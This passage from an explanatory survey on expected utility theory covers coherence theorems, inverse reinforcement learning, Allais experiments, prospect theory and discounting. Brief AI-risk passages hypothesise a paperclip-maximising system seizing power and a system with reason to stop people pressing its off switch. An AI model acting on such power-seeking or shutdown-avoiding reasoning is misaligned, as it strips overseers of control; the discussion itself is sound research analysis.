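Even someone who rejects independence can accept this argument for a series of small bets. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, one bet is worth −£0.40 + 0.25 × £1 = −£0.15, so the cautious agent refuses it. But if she evaluates all 1,000 bets as a single package, a profit is nearly certain, so the package is worth at least £49 to her and she accepts it.

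The Allais choices are different, because nobody expects to face them a thousand times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about choosing a career or a spouse. Even if a gamble would pay off on average over many repetitions, that doesn't settle how someone who will face it once should weigh a small chance of ending up with nothing.

Repetition isn't enough either if one result affects what comes next. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes startups that each have a 20 per cent chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise return nothing. An investor who receives £100,000 every year and puts it into a new startup has an 89 per cent chance of having at least £1 million after ten years, which is what she would have if she had kept the money in the bank at no interest. If she stakes everything in every round, her expected wealth doubles each time,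 but after ten rounds she has only about a one-in-ten-million chance of avoiding bankruptcy. If her utility were proportional to money, then according to expected utility theory she should stake everything every time.

By the law of large numbers, the average is very likely, but not certain, to be close to the expectation. So to conclude that an agent should choose the policy that will very probably do better, we already need a view about how she should treat small probabilities of doing worse.

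### Choosing a successor

Another argument concerns what kind of successor an agent would choose to build. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or rewrite itself, it will only create an agent that thinks similarly in that respect. An agent that settles for any option with a high enough expected utility is not stable in this sense, because building a maximiser may be one of those options.

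A forum post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, turns a version of this idea into a theorem with two axioms. The first, *consequentialism*, is that an agent's behaviour depends only on the list of lotteries it can choose from. This axiom allows absurd behaviour, such as always picking the lottery whose expected value is closest to 12.

The second axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a retiring leader choosing a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, whose probabilities the leader knows. If some candidate would bring about the same lottery as the leader would in every scenario, the leader must choose a successor who gives the same overall lottery as that candidate.

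Frieda can't satisfy both axioms. Suppose she is the leader, and a coin toss decides which scenario her successor will face.

| | First setup | Second setup |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Successor chooses A or B | Successor chooses A or B |
| Tails | Successor chooses C or D | Successor gets D whatever he does |
| Candidate 1 | Would choose B and C | Would choose A |
| Candidate 2 | Would choose B and D | Would choose B |

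In both setups, appointing candidate 1 gives a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. Appointing candidate 2 gives a 55.5 per cent chance of $1 million and a 44.5 per cent chance of nothing. Frieda faces the same two lotteries in the same order, so the first axiom requires her to make the same choice in both setups. But the second axiom requires her to choose differently, because the candidate who acts as she would is candidate 1 in the first setup and candidate 2 in the second.

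The general proof is geometric. With three possible outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and a change from one lottery to another is an arrow between two points. The arrow from B to A has the same length and direction as the arrow from D to C. Frieda refuses to move in that direction in one case and refuses to move in the opposite direction in the other. The post proves that a stable agent never refuses both a direction and its opposite.

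It then proves that any mixture of two refused arrows is also a refused arrow, so a straight line can separate the refused arrows from their opposites. The direction at right angles to this line, pointing away from the refused arrows, gives the utility function, because the agent always picks the available lottery farthest in that direction. If several lotteries tie, the agent chooses among them using a second direction, and so on, much as in Hausner's lists of utilities. The proof works for any finite number of outcomes.

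A critic of independence can reject either axiom. Machina's agent violates the first because her choice in a scenario depends on the risks she ran before it. A resolute leader violates the second because she ranks the overall lotteries and wants a successor who will deliver the best one, even if in some scenarios he makes a choice she would not make if that scenario were her whole problem.

The post motivates the second axiom by pointing out that organisations change their behaviour when their leaders choose successors unlike themselves. This is a reason to expect stable behaviour to last longer, but it doesn't make it irrational for Frieda to appoint someone who will stick to her plan.

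## Does the model rule out any behaviour?

Frieda's choices fit no utility function over amounts of money, but they can fit one over outcomes that also include the risks she could have avoided. If outcomes can include everything an agent has done, any behaviour fits some utility function. It is then unclear what we learn by calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

### A utility function for every policy

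Take any policy that picks one action after each history. Let the utility of a complete history be the number of steps the agent takes before it first departs from that policy. An agent that follows the policy gains one unit at every step. An agent that follows a different policy gains the same amount up to its first departure and nothing afterwards. The original policy therefore has the highest expected utility, however much chance there is in the environment. (In an endless task, discounting keeps the total finite.)

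The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in 2018. He was answering an argument that capable AI systems will avoid exploitable mistakes and therefore maximise expected utility, and so will pursue goals dangerously. His counterexample is a robot that only ever twitches. It maximises the utility function above, and nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing it would mind losing. It could even contain an excellent model of the world, as long as the model had no effect on its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but no theorem about preferences implies this. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts his point that coherence arguments exclude no behaviour.

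The utility function has to stop adding utility after the first departure. Suppose the robot's battery lasts ten steps, but plugging itself in at step 3 would give it five more. If every twitch added one unit, plugging itself in would yield 14 and twitching throughout only 10. Under the function above, plugging itself in yields 2, while twitching throughout still yields 10.

An agent that seems to waste money can still fit the model. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, then another cent to swap back, and so on. She is wasting her money if she cares which pizza she ends up with, but not if she is paying for the enjoyment of making the waiter run to the kitchen.

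### When only the final state matters

John Wentworth, who argued with Lorell that capable agents fill in their preferential gaps, thinks the objection works only because it lets utility depend on anything. He is interested in agents that steer the world towards some state far in the future. Suppose, then, that utility depends only on the state at a final time T, and that each action has a certain result. Let value(s, t) be the best final utility the agent can reach from state s at time t. Then

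value(s, t) = max over s′ of value(s′, t + 1),

where s′ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one step, and value(s, T) is the utility of s. This is the Bellman equation without discounting or rewards along the way. The agent's goal enters only at time T, so the equation for every earlier time is the same whatever the goal is.

This means we can find errors in an agent's values without knowing its goal. A program that computes such values usually stores them in a *cache* so it can look them up later. Wentworth first considers a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If the cache contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we know something is wrong without looking at the rest.

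His next cache holds values for a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number earns points. From 23, she can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay put. Suppose the cache gives these four options values of 40, 55, 72 and 60 on the next turn, but gives 23 a value of 90 on this turn. The largest of the four is 72, so the five entries can't all be right, however the game awards points. A player who trusts them may head for 23 expecting a value of 90 that she can't get. Wentworth thinks people pick up corrupted values too, for example when someone learns to value spreading a message unrelated to her own goals.

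We usually can't read an agent's cache, so Wentworth looks at its choices instead. Suppose an agent takes a cookie when it could have had pizza, pizza when it could have had a carrot, and a carrot when it could have had a cookie. It makes these choices at the same time step but from different starting states. What we can infer from these choices depends on how the agent treats ties.

| If two options have equal value | Taking the cookie over the pizza shows that | The circle of choices implies that |
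|---|---|---|
| The agent picks at random | value(cookie) > value(pizza) | No values fit the choices |
| The agent may pick either | value(cookie) ≥ value(pizza) | All three values are equal |

In the second case, the agent may still have a goal, but none of the three foods can serve it better than the others.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove more generally that in an MDP without chance, where only the final state matters, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. For example, suppose an agent can move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. If it starts in state X, it ends in X, so X must be at least as good as every other state. The same is true of every other starting state, so all the states are equally good. Similarly, if the twitching robot could move a box but leaves it on whichever shelf it finds it,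 no preference about where the box ends up can explain its behaviour.

To test any other policy, we consider each step the agent passes up and compare the final state it reaches with the one it would have reached by taking that step and then following its policy. If the policy is optimal, the state it reaches must be at least as good. If cycles of these comparisons connect all the final states, then all the final states must have equal utility. Otherwise, we can sort the final states into groups and order them so that every comparison between two groups places the later group at least as high. Numbering the groups in this order and using the numbers as utilities makes the policy optimal without making all the utilities equal.

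The theorem depends on the restriction to final states. If earlier steps may carry rewards as well, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding each action it prescribes enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell compare rewards to electric charges. A suitable arrangement of charges can produce any electric field, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. They conclude that if an agent fails their test, any utility function that fits its behaviour must mostly concern things close to the agent in time.

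### Paths, actions and chance

A comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* describes a building with two doors and two prize rooms. A visitor can reach either room from either door, but she always walks straight ahead, which takes her to room A from the front door and room B from the side door. If only the room matters to her, these choices are optimal only if she finds the two rooms equally good. But if the final state also includes her route, and walking straight is worth enough to her, they are the only optimal choices.

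Byrnes makes a more general objection in another comment. Suppose an agent always starts in the same place, and only one path leads to each state. Whatever the agent does, its behaviour is optimal if we assign a value of 1 to the final state it reaches and 0 to all the others. Writing text fits this description if the state is the text so far and each action adds a word, since only one sequence of words produces a given text. Any program that always continues a given text in the same way is therefore optimal under some assignment of values.

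In principle, the physical world might be like this too. If every event leaves some trace, a preference for never using one's little finger could be restated as a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. Byrnes thinks this is a technicality, because different routes lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what a history ledger says in 2050 can do as she likes for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter it, he would say she really cares about the events it records.

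Agents can also care about both their actions and the results. Byrnes describes an AI system that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will eventually be and on whether humans remain in control. Suppose building a factory with permission scores 60 for paperclips and 100 for control, while seizing power, making paperclips and then handing power back scores 100 and 0. If the system averages the two scores, it asks for permission. A ranking of final states can't capture the score for control, because humans are in control at the end of both plans. A system like this might fail Wentworth and Lorell's test even though it cares about paperclips. Byrnes points out that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines.

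Finally, the theorem leaves out chance. Without chance, only the order of the final utilities matters, so the result gives no support to the independence axiom or to the use of expectations. Wentworth and Lorell say that they could easily add random transitions, but that their proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state. (They expect the result to survive small departures from optimality.)

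### What makes the model testable

The simplest way to make the model rule out some behaviour is to limit what utility may depend on. The claim that the driver cares only about her arrival time is false if she takes a slower road home to avoid repeating her morning route. Requiring each reward to depend only on the current state and action is too weak a limit, because such rewards can make any fixed rule from states to actions optimal.

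Another way is to prefer simple utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "it twitches again" over and over, while the other models the world and works out which movements would maximise the robot's utility. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so describing the robot as a maximiser is pointless. A short description of the driver's goal, together with a map, might predict her turns from any junction, even with some roads closed.

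*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) quantifies this idea by comparing two ways of choosing a policy at random. The first draws the policy directly. The second draws a reward function and then picks one of its optimal policies. A policy's coherence is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Suppose a cat can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a garden, and we draw a random reward for being in each.

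| Policy | Drawn directly | Drawn through rewards | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in the kitchen | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Settle in the garden | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always stay put | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always change rooms | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two policies are optimal only if both rewards are exactly equal, which has zero probability.

In small MDPs without chance, the same project trained classifiers to tell random policies from policies that were optimal for randomly drawn rewards. Only some transitions carried a reward. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. A follow-up, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, reports that such classifiers also worked on policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. The measure depends on how we draw the rewards. A modeller who thought the cat might be rewarded for each change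 of room would give the last policy a higher score.

### Many rewards for one policy

A third source of content is watching the agent in different environments. This matters because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One of the candidates is always a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most from worse ones.

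Many of the alternatives look sensible. *Potential shaping* assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Over an endless discounted history, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they can't affect any choice.

We can apply it to the machine owner, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. The expected reward for running a good machine becomes 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = 4.5, and the reward for replacing a worn one becomes −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.

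| | Her real rewards | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 10 | 4.5 |
| Run a worn machine | 4 | 4 |
| Replace a worn machine | −5 | 4 |
| Best choice for a worn machine, as things are | Replace | Replace |
| The same, if γ falls to 0.5 | Run | Replace |
| The same, if γ stays at 0.9 but good machines last only one period | Run | Replace |

An observer who saw her replace worn machines couldn't tell these reward functions apart. If he chose the alternative, he would mispredict her behaviour as soon as her circumstances changed.

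Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward function that fits behaviour in one environment may lead to the wrong policies under any other transition probabilities. It may also do so under any other discount factor, if the agent's actions affect what happens next. Even a tiny change in either can make the inferred reward as wrong as possible by their measure. Their result covers optimal agents and *Boltzmann-rational* ones, which choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β times value).

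An agent that chooses partly at random reveals more about its rewards than an optimal one, because how often it picks a worse option shows how much worse that option is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, for one such model, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the rewards if we know the transition probabilities and the discount factor. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, where rewards may also differ in situations that have zero probability.

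Observing the agent in more environments can narrow down its possible rewards further. If machines start to last only one period and the owner stops replacing them, the observer can reject the alternative rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that an observer who sees an agent act optimally under every possible set of transition probabilities can determine everything about its rewards except their zero point and unit.

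### Goals or mistakes?

Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer without this assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose the driver usually takes the motorway out of habit, although she agrees that the back road is better. All of the following explanations fit everything she does.

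| How she plans | What she values |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, apart from a habit of taking the motorway | Arriving on time |
| As the sensible planner would if every reward were reversed | Arriving late |
| She follows her policy whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her policy recommends, 0 for anything else |
| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her policy recommends, 0 for anything else |

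Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation fits her entire policy, including what she would do in situations she hasn't met.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The last three explanations add very little to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The one in which she wants to be late only adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so the two are about equally simple.

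They argue, without a formal proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last three because it has to specify each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include details like these. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

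This result is compatible with the simplicity test for the twitching robot. In that test, we assume that the agent plans well and check whether a simple goal explains its behaviour. But if we assumed that the driver plans well, we would have to count her habit as one of her goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, and that we can't learn them from behaviour alone. People presumably share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives, but they don't share all of them. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

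Skalse and Abate examine how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before he draws the wrong conclusions. If he assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, that assumption must be exactly right. If he assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, he can still identify the optimal policies as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other and the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. This wouldn't work for the driver, who takes the worse road on most mornings.

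### Will capable agents pursue far-reaching goals?

The argument that Shah criticised also needs the premise that capable agents will care mainly about distant results. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a critic complains that people switch between two claims. The first, that every capable system fits some utility function, is true but harmless. No theorem establishes the second, which is that capable systems will try to maximise things that people also need.

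Wentworth replies that if a system makes and carries out long-term plans that greatly affect distant parts of the world, it must behave roughly as if it were maximising some utility function over those parts. On this argument, the model does rule out some behaviour by such systems, but the argument doesn't show that every capable system will make such plans. He also thinks developers will train systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about resources and can measure them easily.

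Selection might favour consistent behaviour too. *Agency and Coherence* describes hypothetical self-copying creatures with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first, so they end up where they started. Creatures whose reflexes all lead towards a useful situation reach it more often and leave more copies.

However, consistency may slow an agent down. One reply compares an agent that never makes a mistake with one that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes 1 per cent less time per step. The faster agent finishes first if it makes no mistakes, and it has a better than even chance of this on tasks of up to 68 steps. On longer tasks, the slower agent has the advantage.

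In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah about what the arguments imply in practice. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to twitch or ride a dolphin. It will then waste less effort and pursue roughly its old goals more effectively. This seems right for a creature that already has goals, but it doesn't explain where those goals come from. AI Impacts adds that the creature must be able to notice the inconsistency and change its preferences, and must stand to lose enough to make the change a priority. The pressure to become consistent might often be too weak to matter.

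Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, but thinks they could also have other preferences. He admits that a system that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about keeping humans in control. His critics add that a system that would rather nobody pressed its off switch has a reason to stop people pressing it, even if it would shut down once the switch was pressed. Byrnes considers it an open question whether a system could learn a concept such as "humans remain in control" well enough to apply it in unfamiliar situations.

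## How well does the model describe people and language models?

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so experimenters can't test the model until they decide what utility may depend on. In studies of risk, they usually assume people care only about how much money they win or lose. In studies of delay, they assume people care about how much they get and when. Violations are evidence against the model combined with these assumptions. Someone who thinks people also care about regret or fairness can reply that the experimenters left these out when they described the outcomes.

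### The Allais choices in the laboratory

Allais devised his choices as a thought experiment, and the first experimenters presented them to people with imaginary prizes in the millions. Later researchers varied the prizes, the odds and how the choices were presented. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) brings together 81 experiments from 29 studies, including those by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016).

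| Experiment | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky, imaginary prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds | 41.3% | 58.7% | 0% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, the same gambles in three stages | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, imaginary millions | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, real prizes of up to about $28 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
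| Huck and Müller, students, the same real prizes | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real prizes of up to about $23 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

An earlier version of the data set, with 83 experiments, contains 9,152 pairs of answers. About 62 per cent of the pairs fit expected utility. Random answers would fit it half the time, so 62 per cent is not impressive.

The Allais pattern depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. Blavatskyy and colleagues find it mostly when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see each gamble as a plain list of odds. Far fewer people made the Allais choices in Conlisk's three-stage version, which separates the part that the two gambles share from the part where they differ.

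The Allais pattern also depends on the odds. In Allais's version, giving up the certain million moves ten percentage points of probability to the top prize and only one to nothing. When experimenters split the moved probability about evenly between the two, as Baillon and colleagues did, the opposite pattern is more common. This counts against theories designed to explain the Allais pattern, but it doesn't help expected utility, which rules out both patterns.

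The results for small real prizes seem to fit expected utility better. But experiments don't offer real prizes in the millions, and among the experiments with real prizes, larger prizes were associated with more Allais choices. People may therefore depart from expected utility most in rare, high-stakes decisions.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the pattern. The usual explanation is that people value certainty, but Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) find little or no evidence for this in laboratory experiments. They attribute the choices to a dislike of ending up with nothing.

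### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper contains many choices besides their version of Allais's. They asked people to choose between options with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds and reported how many chose each option.

| Choice | What most people chose |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain (80%) |
| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | The chance of 4,000 (65%) |
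| Lose 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4,000 | The gamble (92%) |
| 5 for certain, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 | The gamble (72%) |
| Lose 5 for certain, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 | The certain loss (83%) |

The second choice divides both chances in the first by four, which shouldn't change which option an expected-utility maximiser picks. The third replaces the first's gains with losses, and most people switch from caution to gambling. The last two resemble buying a lottery ticket and buying insurance.

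In another pair of problems, one group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group took the certain option, and 69 per cent of the second group gambled.

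*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed to explain these results, gives a gamble the value

V = Σ w(p) · v(x),

where x is a gain or loss from some reference point, v is its subjective value, and w is the weight a person gives to a probability. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and small probabilities count for more than they should. A version from 1992 applies the weights to the chance of doing at least so well, as Buchak's theory does, but its purpose is to describe people and not to say what is rational.

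The theory explains the first two choices in the table if we use the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. These give an 80 per cent chance a weight of about 0.61, a 25 per cent chance 0.29, and a 20 per cent chance 0.26. If 3,000 has a value of 1, then 4,000 has a value of about 1.29. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.79, which is less than the 1 for the certain 3,000. The 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34, which is more than the 0.29 for the 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

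Later researchers have repeated several of these experiments, generally with weaker results. *Predictable or Not?* reports that 66 per cent of 105 people in Hong Kong took a certain HK$240 over a 25 per cent chance of HK$1,000, compared with 84 per cent in Tversky and Kahneman's original, which used US dollars. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated a problem that presents the same final amounts as gains or as losses. The description clearly mattered, but most people avoided the gamble in both cases, 84 per cent when they saw gains and 56 per cent when they saw losses. Tan, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China*, tested 37 villagers from an isolated society of about 4,000 people. The villagers took risks for small chances of gain and avoided small chances of loss, as the theory predicts.

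Researchers now dispute whether dividing both chances by the same number changes people's preferences. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that random errors can produce this effect in ordinary choice experiments, so they asked people to state amounts instead. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes one such question, in which a person states the prize that would make a 40 per cent chance of winning it as good as a 20 per cent chance of winning 30. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same answer when both chances shrink in proportion. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic departure from this. Critics reply that asking for amounts introduces its own bias, and that the effect still appears in much of the existing data under a stricter test based on choices.

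### Thousands of gambles

Allais, like Kahneman and Tversky, picked gambles to expose the theory's weaknesses. We need a wider range of gambles to find out how often it fails elsewhere. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices online for 9,831 pairs of gambles and paid each participant according to one of their choices.

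The researchers trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted how many people would choose each gamble, rather than assuming a particular one. They then dropped the theory's assumptions one by one and tested each model on about 1,000 pairs of gambles it had not seen.

| Model | What it allows | Pairs where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility for each payoff | 81.4% |
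| Prospect theory | Any weight for each probability as well | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weighting functions, blended to suit the pair | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Any effect of either gamble on the choice | 84.8% |

Expected utility therefore correctly predicts which gamble is more popular in about four pairs out of five. Prospect theory gets nine more pairs right in every thousand, and the best model gets 34 more. This measure is lenient, because a prediction counts as correct whether it puts the share of people choosing the popular gamble at 51 or 95 per cent. It also tests only predictions about the majority, not about individuals.

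Letting one gamble affect how people value the other produced the biggest improvement on the researchers' main measure, the squared error in the predicted share of people who choose each gamble. Neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows this effect. If a gamble's value depends on the alternative, a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Rival models can differ more in squared error than the table suggests. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest in which 20 submitted models predicted people's choices in 60 new problems. The only entry that used no psychological theory came sixteenth. In a separate comparison on problems with known odds and no feedback, a model called BEAST had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, against 14 for the best version of prospect theory. BEAST starts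 from the expected value of each gamble and adds the results of a few imagined draws, so it predicts that people tend to avoid an option they would often regret. It had more training data than its rivals, but the extra data came from other kinds of problems.

Some of the choices in the large online data set appear to be guesses. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained a network on laboratory choices. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems but 17 on the online ones. Online participants split more evenly between the gambles than laboratory participants did, even when one gamble was plainly better. Adding guesses and other random errors to the laboratory network cut its error on the online problems to about 12 points. Peterson and colleagues' mixture model has a special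 rule for pairs in which one gamble is better in every way, so part of its advantage may come from predicting inattention.

### Choices between now and later

If someone has a constant discount factor, adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one she prefers. In a simple version of *hyperbolic* discounting, she divides the size of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives, so adding the same delay to both rewards can change her preference.

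| When the rewards arrive | Value of 100 on the earlier day | Value of 110 on the later day | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | 100 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | 110 |

She plans to wait for the 110, but if she still discounts in this way after 30 days, she will take the 100.

An ordinary Bellman equation can't describe her, because the weight she gives one day relative to the day before depends on when she is asked. Today, she values a reward on day 31 at 31/32, or about 97 per cent, of the same reward on day 30. When day 30 comes, she values the day-31 reward at half of one received that day.

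In a well-known 1981 study, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in the future instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. If utility is proportional to money, these answers imply monthly discount factors of about 0.75, 0.90 and 0.98, so no single factor fits all three. In 1995, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein tested directly for preference reversals by offering people a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As they shortened the delays to both rewards, 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger reward to the smaller one.

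Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discount more in total when an experimenter divides a long delay into shorter ones. This is another possible explanation for the answers Thaler collected, because people would then discount more per day over a month than over a year, even if they were no more impatient about the present than about the future.

Experiments with money may also fail to measure how people value consumption. Someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today, so her choice may depend on her savings and debts instead. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore compared choices about money with choices about unpleasant work. People showed very little bias towards the present in their choices about money, but considerably more in their choices about work, where they put off tasks they had earlier planned to do. The people who did this were also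 more likely to want a way of binding themselves to their plans.

However, people can change their minds without discounting hyperbolically. Yoram Halevy found in 2015 that many people who changed their minds had stationary preferences on each date, but that these preferences differed from one date to another. So the evidence against a constant discount factor is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

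### Dopamine and errors in value

A brain might learn values in roughly the way that a Bellman equation suggests, even if the resulting choices don't fit a single discount factor. In *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent revises its estimate of a state's value after each step by a fraction of the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The error is positive when the reward r and the next state s′ turn out better than the agent expected. If the agent's estimates satisfy the Bellman equation for its policy, the errors average to zero.

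Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Every state has an estimated value of 0 before training, and training raises the light's estimated value to 1.

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. At first they fire when the juice arrives. After training they fire at the light instead, and their activity drops if the juice doesn't come. A 2013 experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues suggests that the signal also causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected reward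 arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this account in 2022. In their model, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what might have caused it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They found, for example, that dopamine responses to sugar water grew as mice received more of it at random times, and argued that an error signal would not do this. Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards. The dopamine response to the original cue fell if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue preceded them. Jeong's model didn't predict this result, but temporal-difference learning did, as long as its states included the waiting time between trials.

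The reply shows that how well temporal-difference learning fits the data depends heavily on the choice of states. A researcher who can add states after seeing the data can make it fit many results, so testing the theory requires independent evidence about which states the animal distinguishes.

Dopamine neurons also seem to discount at different rates, as Paul Masset and colleagues reported in mice in 2025. Averaging over neurons with different constant discount factors gives a discount rate that falls with delay, much as in hyperbolic discounting. If half the neurons use a factor of 0.5 and half use 0.9, a reward one step away has an average weight of 0.7, and a reward two steps away has 0.53. The first step cuts the weight by 30%, the second by about 24%, and each further step by a smaller percentage.

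Even a perfect match between dopamine and the error δ would not establish that animals maximise expected discounted reward. The error describes how an animal revises its values, and the animal might still choose badly given those values.

### Fitting utilities to a language model

Language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer. Researchers usually describe two outcomes, ask the model to pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. They then assign each outcome a utility so that the larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to pick the outcome with the higher one. In a simple version of this *Thurstonian* method, a gap of 1 means that the model picks the higher-utility outcome 84 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98 per cent. So if the model picks A over B 84 per cent of the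 time, and B over C equally often, it should pick A over C 98 per cent of the time.

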